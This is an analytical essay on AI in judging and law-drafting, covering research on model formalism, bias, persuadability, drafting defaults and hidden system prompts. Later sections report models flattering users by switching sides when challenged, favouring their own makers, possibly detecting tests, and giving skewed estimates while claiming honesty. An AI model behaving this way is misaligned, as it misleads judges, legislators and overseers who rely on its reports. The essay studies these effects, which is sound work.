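The state appealed the longer-lasting injunction that followed. At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, according to Arrington (2026), *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The teachers and students who sued have therefore lost their protection for now.

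Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in 2025 after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations in it. An intern had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quoted law teacher David Kemp, who would rather teach interns when not to use AI than ban it.

These were plain errors, and in Mississippi the state's lawyers, who knew whom they were facing in court, reported them within two days. The invented phrases are more worrying than the invented parties, because a judge who thinks that a statute targets "institutional bias" by name may read it as broader than it is. A draft that quoted the statute correctly but summarised it in slightly more hostile or kinder terms could also have affected the decision, and nobody could have caught that by looking up a name.

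### What court systems tell their judges

The findings of the survey of federal judges suggest a need for more training and clear policies, according to *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) from Northwestern University, whose researchers worked on the survey. Several court systems already have guidance, and most of it lets judges use models for some tasks but not to decide cases.

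| Court system | Main advice |
|---|---|
| England and Wales (2023, revised 2025) | Judges are personally responsible for what they issue; models can help with summaries but are not recommended for legal research or analysis |
| US federal courts (interim, July 2025) | Judges may use AI but should be careful not to delegate core judicial functions |
| Federal Court of Canada (December 2023) | The court will not use AI to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public |
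| New South Wales, Australia (late 2024) | Judges should not use generative AI to write their reasons or to analyse evidence for them |

The English guidance advises against using models for legal research, which is the most common use among American judges. It is also hard to separate helping a judge from deciding the case, because even a judge who asks only for a summary of a 300-page record receives the model's selection of which facts matter. The New South Wales rule is the clearest of the four on this point, though judges lose the time that a good summary would save.

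### A war-crimes appeal

Researchers studying how a model would decide a case need something to compare it with. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, solved this by repeating experiments that other researchers had already run on real judges.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. This made four versions of the case, so an even split would give each only about eight judges. Precedent is supposed to affect the outcome, but sympathy for the defendant is not.

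Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to GPT-4o. Law students had also taken part in the original research.

| Decision-maker | Did sympathy matter? | Did precedent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Yes | Much less |
| Law students | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes, strongly |

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning it applied the legal rules and disregarded everything else. The opposite view, legal *realism*, holds that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them. Posner described the effect of sympathy on the judges as marginal, and its size would be hard to estimate with about eight judges per version.

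They then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. It would mention the sympathetic facts but treat them as legally irrelevant. Formalism was therefore a default, since nobody had asked for it, but it was also unusually hard to change.

### A car accident

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a task that 61 federal judges had done. In the case, a driver gives a friend a lift, an accident injures the passenger, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law for choosing between states was a rule or a standard. Under a rule, the court might always apply the law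 of the place where the accident happened, while under a standard it might apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

GPT-5 followed the law in 100 percent of cases, and the judges did so in 52 percent. About 32 of the 61 judges followed the law, close to the 50 percent expected from choosing between two states at random. The judges followed the law more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

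The score for standards is open to more doubt than the score for rules. Under a standard, an answer that differs from the researchers' may be a defensible reading and not a mistake. Under the rule, there is much less room for this defence. The judges also made some factual and legal errors, as Posner said in an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

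### Why Posner and Saran do not conclude that models judge better

Posner and Saran argue that a judge's readiness to depart from a rule can be valuable, because following a rule sometimes leads to a bad result. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote their conclusion that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength". In the lecture, Posner asked whether people would want law students to be judges. The comparison with students supports his view if experienced judges are better at the job than students.

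His explanation for the pattern is that models learn from published opinions, in which judges justify their decisions by legal rules. He calls these justifications the "official story" of law. If a judge felt sorry for a defendant and then found a precedent that allowed a lighter result, the opinion would cite the precedent but probably wouldn't mention the sympathy. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn to write as though only precedent mattered.

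He also argues that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, so a losing party cannot rely on those reasons. The same is true of people, as the official story implies, but lawyers can at least question a judge at a hearing. He adds that human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to public and political pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce with models.

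The argument from wisdom is plausible, but the experiments show only that sympathy affected the judges, not that the judges used it to avoid unjust results. If two defendants committed the same acts and one did better because he made a nicer impression, many people would call that unfair. The Washington Post wrote, in an extract in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, that the result highlights either judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and perhaps both. Wisdom seems a weaker explanation in the car accident case, because some judges got the facts or the law wrong. A model could help such judges by checking the reasoning in a draft.

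Claude wrote a summary of Posner and Saran's first paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, and they published it after light editing. In the summary, Claude suggested that a model could be especially valuable where strict application of rules is desirable. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases. This is a small example of people noticing a value judgment in a model's draft, but they had an advantage over most judges because they had spent months thinking about that question.

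### One detail at a time

A model that resists sympathy in two cases may still be swayed by other things it should ignore. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested for such influences using 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases. They changed one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions of the facts, and asked models for the sentence. The 65 kinds of detail covered the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, and the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They did not test a detail on crimes for which the law makes it relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

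Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of documents in which the model's answer changed with the detail. If *pₗ* is that share for detail *l*, and *wₗ* is a weight that depends on the number of documents, then

inconsistency = Σₗ wₗpₗ / Σₗ wₗ

The average was above 15 percent. Some of this may be random variation between runs, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

Hu and colleagues' test for bias is better evidence, because it measures changes in a consistent direction. If a model gives men 100 months and women 200 months for identical crimes, it is biased against women. A third measure compares the model's sentences with those of human judges. If the judges actually gave both groups 150 months, the model is equally inaccurate for men and women, though still biased. Hu and colleagues found inconsistency, bias and unequal accuracy across the 16 models they tested, with the strongest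 biases on demographic details. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer.

Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges tended to be more biased. This may be because they learned the biases in real sentencing, although a correlation cannot establish that. If they did, a court that chose the model that best predicted the court's past decisions might also get one of the more biased models.

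Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested four models on a divorce under Czech law, which does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. They described a couple with children, gave one parent a serious problem such as drug use or violence, and asked the models to propose how to divide the children's time. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The table shows the average share of time given to a parent who had repeatedly harmed the other parent physically.

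| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 41% | 34% | 40% |

Llama gave Eve more time than Adam, but in the neutral version it gave Parent2 almost as much time as Eve, so the difference probably came from other facts, such as the second parent's parental leave. Claude Haiku, by contrast, treated Parent1 and Parent2 alike but gave a violent Eve more than twice as much time as a violent Adam.

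That result may have a simpler explanation than a preference for mothers. The 68 percent for Eve and the 30 percent for Parent2 add up to nearly 100, so the model, or the program that collected its answers, may sometimes have given the harmed parent's share as the violent parent's. It would be odd for a model to reward violence with extra time, even for a parent it favoured. The researchers did not generally keep the full replies, which would have shown whether the shares were swapped. They call their results preliminary and had not yet tested them for statistical significance. The study is a good reason to investigate these models further, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they favour mothers.

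### How much does a good advocate matter?

A judge should listen to both sides and be open to persuasion, but a judge who always agrees with the more skilful lawyer is letting the lawyers decide the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how easily models are persuaded.

They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument for each side. The advocates swapped sides at random, so if only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. If two advocates win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* contests, the judge model's persuadability is

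p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A value of 0 means it made no difference who argued the case, and 0.5 means one advocate won every time. If an advocate wins 75 percent of the contests, the value is 0.25.

All 20 judges could be persuaded to some extent. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The table shows five of the judges, with the results of three further tests.

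| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Changes after a one-sided argument | Changes when it also sees its earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the later tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

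GPT-5 nano changed its decision in 58 percent of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, even though it looks like the most independent model in the first column. The better advocate probably swayed it least because it could not distinguish better arguments from worse ones. Anyone who used only the first test to choose a model for a court might pick the worst one in the table.

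Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for nearly all the models, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, so two runs can disagree by chance up to 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). That is more than the 11 percent disagreement after reversing the order of the arguments. For Claude Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 6 percent, so its 18 percent is harder to attribute to chance. A better comparison would repeat the prompts with the arguments in their original order.

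The last two columns are more relevant to a judge who chats with a model in private. When Claude Sonnet read the facts and an argument against its earlier decision, it changed sides in 11 percent of cases. When the prompt also included that decision, so that the argument looked like a user disagreeing with it, Claude changed sides in 55 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. So a judge who disagreed with Claude's first answer would often have got it to agree, whichever side it had taken first.

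Some of the persuasion seems legitimate. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without it in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as style. But the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, and neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments aren't a very reliable standard either.

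Arguments based mainly on a law's text did better than those based mainly on its purpose. We would expect this preference from a formalist judge, but Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so purpose-based arguments may lose because the cases are weak.

### Constitutional questions

Most of those appeals took place within an agreed body of law, but in US constitutional law, judges also disagree about how to read the text. An originalist asks what the words meant when the country adopted them. Other judges give more weight to precedent, or to how society has changed since. A judge's choice of method can decide an abortion case before anyone looks at the details.

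In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases. *Dobbs* (2022) ended the federal constitutional right to abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) concerned race in university admissions. The models mostly agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the prompt. When Coan and Surden replied with standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could make, both models reversed their answers every time.

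They conclude that a model cannot spare a judge from making value judgments. Under their "law of conservation of judgment", a judgment removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. If a judge tells the model to reason as an originalist, the judge has chosen the method. If the judge names no method, the model must still use one or mix several, and the answer will depend on the model's default. The model's confident legal prose can easily hide that a choice was made.

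The experiment covered only two cases, both famous enough for long debates about them to have appeared in the models' training data. Both models are also more than two years old. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that some newer models are much less likely to change their answers under pressure, but stability would not solve the problem Coan and Surden describe. A model that consistently applied originalism would be more predictable than one that switched under pressure, but its answers would still favor one side of a dispute between judges.

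### Why a model can ignore sympathy but follow the framing

A model can disregard a sympathetic defendant and still change its decision when the parties appear in a different order. A partial explanation is the official account that judges give of their decisions. Judicial opinions often mention a hardship and then explain that the law does not allow the court to consider it, and a model can learn to repeat that pattern. Opinions don't explain that the judge read the defendant's brief first and discounted it for that reason. They also don't usually warn against agreeing with whoever spoke last, and preference training may teach a model to agree in this way.

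The cases also differ in difficulty. In the war-crimes appeal, the researchers supplied a precedent that favored one result, which gave the model a strong reason to choose it. Suttle and Lillis chose cases where good judges had disagreed. In close cases like these, a small change in wording or order can reverse a model's answer, as it can with an unclear insurance clause.

Nobody seems to have tested both influences on the same cases with the same models. An experiment could vary the precedent, the defendant's character and the order of the arguments together, in easy cases and hard ones. Until then, this explanation is partly a guess, though it fits the results. A judge who sees that a sad story didn't change a model's answer can conclude little about whether the wording of the question did.

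### Strict rule-following as a value choice

People have argued for centuries about how strictly courts should apply rules, and each answer helps some people at the expense of others. A model that always applies the rule follows one of these answers, even though it can look neutral because it does not favour either party.

The 1991 robocall bill set a five-second limit for releasing the line. Suppose a school's machine takes six seconds during a flood warning because of a fault at the telephone company. A strict judge would find a violation, while a more flexible one might ask what the rule was for and excuse the school. Strictness protects the next person whose line a telemarketer ties up for six seconds, and it lets businesses know exactly what they must do. Flexibility protects people in situations the legislature did not foresee, but it gives judges more room to favour parties they like.

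US judges already differ in how strictly they apply the law, and a litigant can appeal a strict judge's ruling to a court that may be more flexible. If hundreds of judges used the same formalist model to draft rulings, their decisions could become stricter even though no legislature, court or voter had chosen that. This would be quiet normative steering if the judges thought the drafts simply stated the law. Automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, would make the change more likely. No study has yet measured whether judges who use models become stricter, so this is a prediction from how models behave on their own.

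Other models may have different defaults on questions that the law leaves open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can receive full compensation. Suppose a baker has agreed to supply a school with cakes for $1,000 and a hotel offers $1,500 for them. If the school can buy similar cakes elsewhere for $1,200, the baker can pay it the extra $200 and still be $300 better off.

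Some scholars consider this efficient, and others think people should keep their promises. In the basic version of the test, where the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Two leading models can therefore take nearly opposite positions on a question where neither answer misstates the law, although advice given to individuals doesn't show how either model would decide a lawsuit. A court that buys one of these models for its price or accuracy could also get its position on breaking contracts.

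Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI without always disclosing it. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If a judge privately adopts a model's draft in such a case, the parties can still challenge the ruling on appeal. But they may not know that a preference for a strict reading came from the model, and the judge may not know either.

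## How can a value choice enter a legal text without anyone deciding on it?

A judge who adopts a model's draft ruling is still applying an existing law, but someone who asks a model for a new law may supply only a sentence and leave the rest to the model. Suppose a city requires landlords to hold a licence, and a council committee tells its drafting office to "let the city suspend the licences of unsafe landlords, with fair process". The committee has decided on its aim and wants landlords to get a hearing, but it has decided little else.

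### One instruction, 128 drafts

The instruction leaves at least seven drafting choices open.

| Open point | One option | Another option | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | City "may" suspend | City "shall" suspend | Whether officials can let a landlord off |
| Burden of proof | City must prove danger | Owner must prove safety | Who loses when the evidence is unclear |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | How sure the hearing officer must be |
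| Timing | Hearing first | Suspension first | Who bears the risk during the wait |
| Small owners | Exempt | Covered | Whether the law protects tenants in small buildings |
| Private right to sue | None | Tenants can sue | Whether tenants have to rely on the city |
| Expiry date | Five years | None | Which side has to win another vote |

Two options on each of seven points give 2⁷ = 128 drafts, and all of them fit the instruction. The real number is higher, since a "small owner" could have two homes or ten. Here is one of the 128, Draft A:

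> The Department may suspend a rental licence if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that the property endangers its occupants. The Department shall give the owner written notice and a hearing before a suspension takes effect. This section does not apply to owners of four or fewer homes. Only the Department may enforce this section. This section expires five years after enactment.

Draft B is another:

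> The Department shall suspend a rental licence if an inspector reports that the property endangers its occupants. The suspension takes effect when the owner receives written notice. The Department shall hold a hearing within ten days and shall lift the suspension if the owner proves by a preponderance of the evidence that the property is safe. An occupant may bring a civil action to enforce this section.

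Both drafts use the ordinary vocabulary of licensing law. A committee member who checked for fair process would find written notice and a hearing in each, but the drafts differ on all seven points.

Suppose an inspector reports dangerous wiring in a block of twelve flats and the owner disagrees. Under Draft A, the owner keeps the licence unless the city wins a hearing, and the city may decide not to bring the case. If the inspector is right, the tenants live with the risk of fire in the meantime. Under Draft B, the owner loses the licence on receiving the notice and must prove the building is safe before getting it back. If the inspector is wrong, the owner has no licence until then. Draft A also spares a landlord with three flats the expense of a hearing, but it leaves that landlord's tenants without the law's protection.

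Readers can't always tell whom a phrase favours by reading it alone. "Clear and convincing evidence" helps the owner in Draft A, where the city has to meet that standard, but it would hurt the owner in Draft B, where the owner would have to meet it.

Draft B settles two of the points by omission. It covers small owners because it does not exempt them, and it has no end date because, by default, a law stays in force until someone repeals it. A reviewer who checks the draft line by line will find nothing about either point. Both drafts and the table also omit whether tenants may stay in a building whose owner has lost the licence. If they have to leave, some of the people Draft B protects could lose their homes.

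A model can favour one kind of law without a strong preference on any single point. If each of the seven choices were a coin toss, Draft A's exact combination would appear in one draft out of 128, or 0.8 percent. If the model chose Draft A's option 80 percent of the time on each point, independently, the combination would appear in about 21 percent of drafts (0.8⁷). In practice, the choices are probably not independent, because a model continues from what it has already written.

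Quiet normative steering occurs if a model supplies Draft A, the committee takes it for the natural way to write such a law, and nobody would have chosen those terms had they seen the options. It would be ordinary politics if the committee had compared these drafts and picked one.

### Where the defaults come from

A model might settle such points in at least five ways. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each, mostly in tasks other than drafting statutes.

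| Route | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of existing law | Models fill in a missing country, often the same one | Common statutory wording decides points such as "may" or "shall" |
| Training on examples and preferences | Training can give a model opinions and exaggerate an imbalance | Those opinions affect the clauses it drafts |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions change answers | A drafting tool's instructions change whom a bill protects |
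| Agreement with the user | Models adapt to a user's opinion or political identity | A draft leans towards whoever typed the request |
| Convergence | Different models write similar text for some open-ended requests | They choose the same options on legal points |

A model asked for a licensing clause will tend to produce the wording that similar clauses usually have. If most licensing laws in its training data use "may", the draft probably will too. The closest measurement is of which country's law a model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 percent of the replies to English prompts assumed US law, and 53.3 percent of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed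 Chinese law. All seven models leaned the same way, whether an American or a Chinese company had made them.

A council in Leeds that asked for the landlord law in English might therefore get the phrase "preponderance of the evidence", the American term for what British lawyers call the "balance of probabilities". A British lawyer would spot the phrase at once, but might not suspect that the tenants' right to sue had also come from American practice, because that clause would look normal in either country. The experiment's prompts only named a topic, though, and a real request would usually contain more clues about where the law would apply.

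Models fill gaps in other kinds of work too. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements that a user might have for a model that explains code, advises on trips or writes product descriptions, then left some of them out of the prompt. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements but only 22.9 percent for requirements that apply under certain conditions. If drafting is similar, a model will reliably number the sections of a bill but often miss an exception that the sponsor would have wanted.

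These defaults also changed without warning. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to write text that a reader could skim, though nobody had asked for that. Specifying everything is only a partial remedy, because the models followed each instruction less well as the list grew longer. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but a drafter still has to realise that the timing of a hearing is a choice before specifying it.

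Imitation is mainly a problem for a council that wants to depart from the usual rule. Models had trouble with unusual terms in Arbel and Hoffman's contracts.

### Opinions picked up in training

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues found that training on example responses usually shapes a model's values more than the preference training that follows. They trained four base models on two public collections of such examples and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

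One collection consisted of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT that tended to give neutral answers. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training on the other collection, synthetic exercises meant to teach a model to follow instructions, raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 15 points, although the exercises' purpose had nothing to do with immigration.

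Ordinary preference training then changed these positions relatively little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. However, one training method still raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Preference training could change the models' positions when the researchers created pairs of answers with clearly different values.

Training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, trained models on each mixture, and counted how often the models sided with each group. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority, then

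agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A model that reproduced a mixture with 70 percent of its answers from group 1 would score 0.7. The models' scores were generally further from an even split than the mixture was. This effect largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but they still learned to prefer the group with more examples. Further training on a balanced mixture did not always remove the preference.

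This is good evidence that a developer can give a model a political leaning without intending to, but weaker evidence about statutes. Survey questions are direct requests for an opinion, whereas few people think of the burden of proof at a licensing hearing as a matter of opinion. A model that takes a clear position on rent control may have no consistent habit in assigning that burden.

### Instructions the user does not see

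Most platforms instruct their models to conceal the system prompt, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). The prompts that outsiders have recovered contain statements about values as well as instructions about style. *Position is Power* (2025) found that every model tested described demographic groups in a more biased way when information about the groups came from the system prompt rather than from the user.

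An instruction can affect values even if it does not mention them. Wang and Suresh's prompt to "give only one answer" seems to concern only format. But models answering in English usually picked one country when given this instruction, whereas without it they often compared several countries or kept to general principles. A company that sells drafting software might add a similar line so that customers get a bill without commentary. The landlord committee would then receive Draft A or Draft B without a note that the timing of the hearing was an open question.

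Telling a model to be balanced is not a reliable remedy, because a model does not always act on the values stated in its system prompt, as *From Bias to Positionality* also notes.

### Agreement with the person asking

Sycophancy can affect a draft as well as the answer to a judge's question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two causes in a test of 13 models on US policy questions. Some models adapted more to the user's stated opinion, and others to a label for the user's political identity, from which a model has to infer what such a person would think. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) examines subtler cues, including contested terms and slanted premises.

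The committee's phrase "unsafe landlords" could be such a cue. A request to regulate "housing providers with open safety complaints" describes many of the same people but might produce a gentler draft. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that legislators are especially vulnerable to this because they are often making the case for something they already want to pass.

A sponsor is entitled to their view, so a draft that leans towards it is not a problem in itself. The lean is a problem if the model guesses that view wrongly, or if a non-partisan drafter pastes in a tenants' group's complaint as background and the model mistakes it for the drafter's opinion.

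### Do different models choose alike?

An office that got Draft A from one model could ask another for a second draft, but the two models may have the same defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. The average similarity between different models was 71 to 82 percent. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

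Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from the shared topic. Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still passed the 80 percent mark that the original researchers had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In a repeat of the metaphor test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the replies compared time to a river. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people may also favor that metaphor.

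The scoring method would not work well for law. It would probably rate Draft A and Draft B as very similar because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary, even though they disagree on every point in the table. Measuring convergence in law requires counting which options the drafts choose on each point. The limited evidence on convergence is mixed. Some models assumed the same country's law, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice about breaking a contract.

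Models may share defaults because developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller model picked up a larger one's opinions even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. An office that bought a second model to check the first might not know that one was trained on the other's output.

### How a definition closes a question

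Both landlord drafts also contain a choice that the table did not list. The committee wrote about unsafe *landlords*, but both drafts cover only unsafe *property*. An unsafe landlord could be someone whose building is dangerous today, someone with a long record of violations who repairs each fault just before the hearing, or someone who threatens tenants in a well-maintained building. Neither draft would help a tenant whose building is safe but whose landlord has threatened her.

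This is an example of ambiguity collapse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide the damage into several kinds, and three of them fit this definition well.

The committee never sees the versions about repeat offenders or threats, which is a *loss of alternatives*. It may still think of them, but nothing in the draft prompts it to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models produced only a small set of generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", and less common but reasonable ones hardly appeared.

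The phrase "endangers its occupants" is also a case of *normative smuggling*. It sounds like a technical question for an inspector, but it contains the judgment that physical hazards justify taking away a licence and intimidation does not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this with the word "obesity", which people use as a description even though it often carries a moral judgment about discipline.

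The term *loss of residuals* applies to cases that fit no category well. Suppose the lift in a five-storey building has been broken for months and a tenant on the top floor uses a wheelchair. It is hard to say whether the building endangers her. If the city uses a model to sort complaints into "dangerous" and "not dangerous", her complaint will get one label or the other, and officials may never learn that it was a borderline case.

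Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a precise definition can also undo an agreement that depended on a vague word. The committee members may have agreed on "unsafe landlords" because each pictured a different kind of landlord. A draft that covers only buildings could lose some of their votes, or keep them because nobody noticed the difference.

A law still needs definitions, because if it left "unsafe" undefined, an inspector or a judge would have to choose the meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, but suggest that software should show several interpretations side by side with short reasons. For the landlord law, the drafter could ask for three definitions and a list of the people each would leave out. The model might still miss an unusual meaning, but the committee would know it had a decision to make.

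### Steering on purpose

A developer, a vendor or an outsider who gains influence over a model could also cause such shifts deliberately, for commercial or political reasons. If a landlords' association owned the company that supplied the council's drafting software, the company would have an obvious reason to prefer Draft A. If it told the council about this preference, that would be open advocacy.

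According to *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the system prompt of the company's chatbot Grok concerning sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The example does not involve legislation, but it shows that at least one company has given a general chatbot hidden instructions on a political subject.

The conflict of interest is clearest when the law is about AI. Suppose the council next wants to regulate software that screens people applying for flats. If the software discriminates, the law could make either the landlord who used it or the company that made it pay. An instruction to "make AI tenant screening fair" doesn't settle which, and the company whose model writes the draft may have a financial interest in the answer.

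Finke and Casper tested whether models favour their makers when discussing the news. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative stories about those companies and scored how favourable the replies were. Some stories are worse than others, and some models give more favourable replies in general, so the researchers adjusted for both before measuring how much more favourably models treated their own makers. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism.

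| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

The differences are too small to see in a single conversation. Priestley once asked a model about the risks of AI, partly to see whether it would acknowledge them, and was surprised that it did. Her question could have exposed a model that refused to criticise AI at all, but not an effect this small. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism. That could be progress, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested.

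Finke and Casper's results do not show whether anyone intended the favouritism. A company could have trained for it, or it could have been an accident of training on documents that employees wrote. They also consider that a model may have developed the tendency without either cause. The same uncertainty would apply to a bill, because Draft A would read the same whether it came from old statutes or from a vendor with an interest in the outcome. The remedy would differ, since better instructions may correct an accident but will not stop someone who wants the result. Deliberate steering could also be limited to one subject, which is why tests for hidden objectives matter.

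Asking a model to explain itself may not reveal a value choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Many models shifted their estimates towards that side. Claude models often revised the number until it would trigger the donation, while repeatedly stating that it was their honest estimate. Qwen models were more likely to say openly that they were aiming for the donation.

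In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability of a crash in AI shares when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their maker, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues note that many of the effects are small and some of the tasks are artificial. They also developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

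Buying a model from a company with no stake in the bill would remove only part of the problem. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found a preference for AI as a field in all 11 models they tested. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent. Whether this bias would soften a clause on liability is unknown, but a council could not assume that switching suppliers would avoid it.

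### Lobbyists already do this

Interest groups wrote bills long before chatbots existed, and few voters learned which bills they had written. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that the risks of AI-written law are "not dramatically different from what we endure today". They point out that lobbyists draft text for legislators free of charge, and cite a study of US state bills that found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text.

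Without a model, a part-time council might use a template from the landlords' association, which would probably resemble Draft A because the association wanted it to. A model has no client in the dispute, so its draft might well be fairer. Unexamined wording was entering legal texts before AI, but lobbying differs from a model default in ways that affect whether anybody finds out about the value choice.

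Copied text can be traced. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a 2025 report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues searched 1,804 US bills on AI for sentences from three model bills. They counted a bill as a close match if at least ten of its sentences were nearly the same as sentences in a model bill. One of the model bills reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff. Nine bills matched it closely, including five in 2024 but only one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the drop.

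Searching for matching sentences requires the original text, and journalists had to obtain Workday's. But a language model's default has no original text to compare drafts against. If a hundred councils asked a model for the landlord law, they might get a hundred differently worded drafts that all put the hearing first, and the search could miss the pattern.

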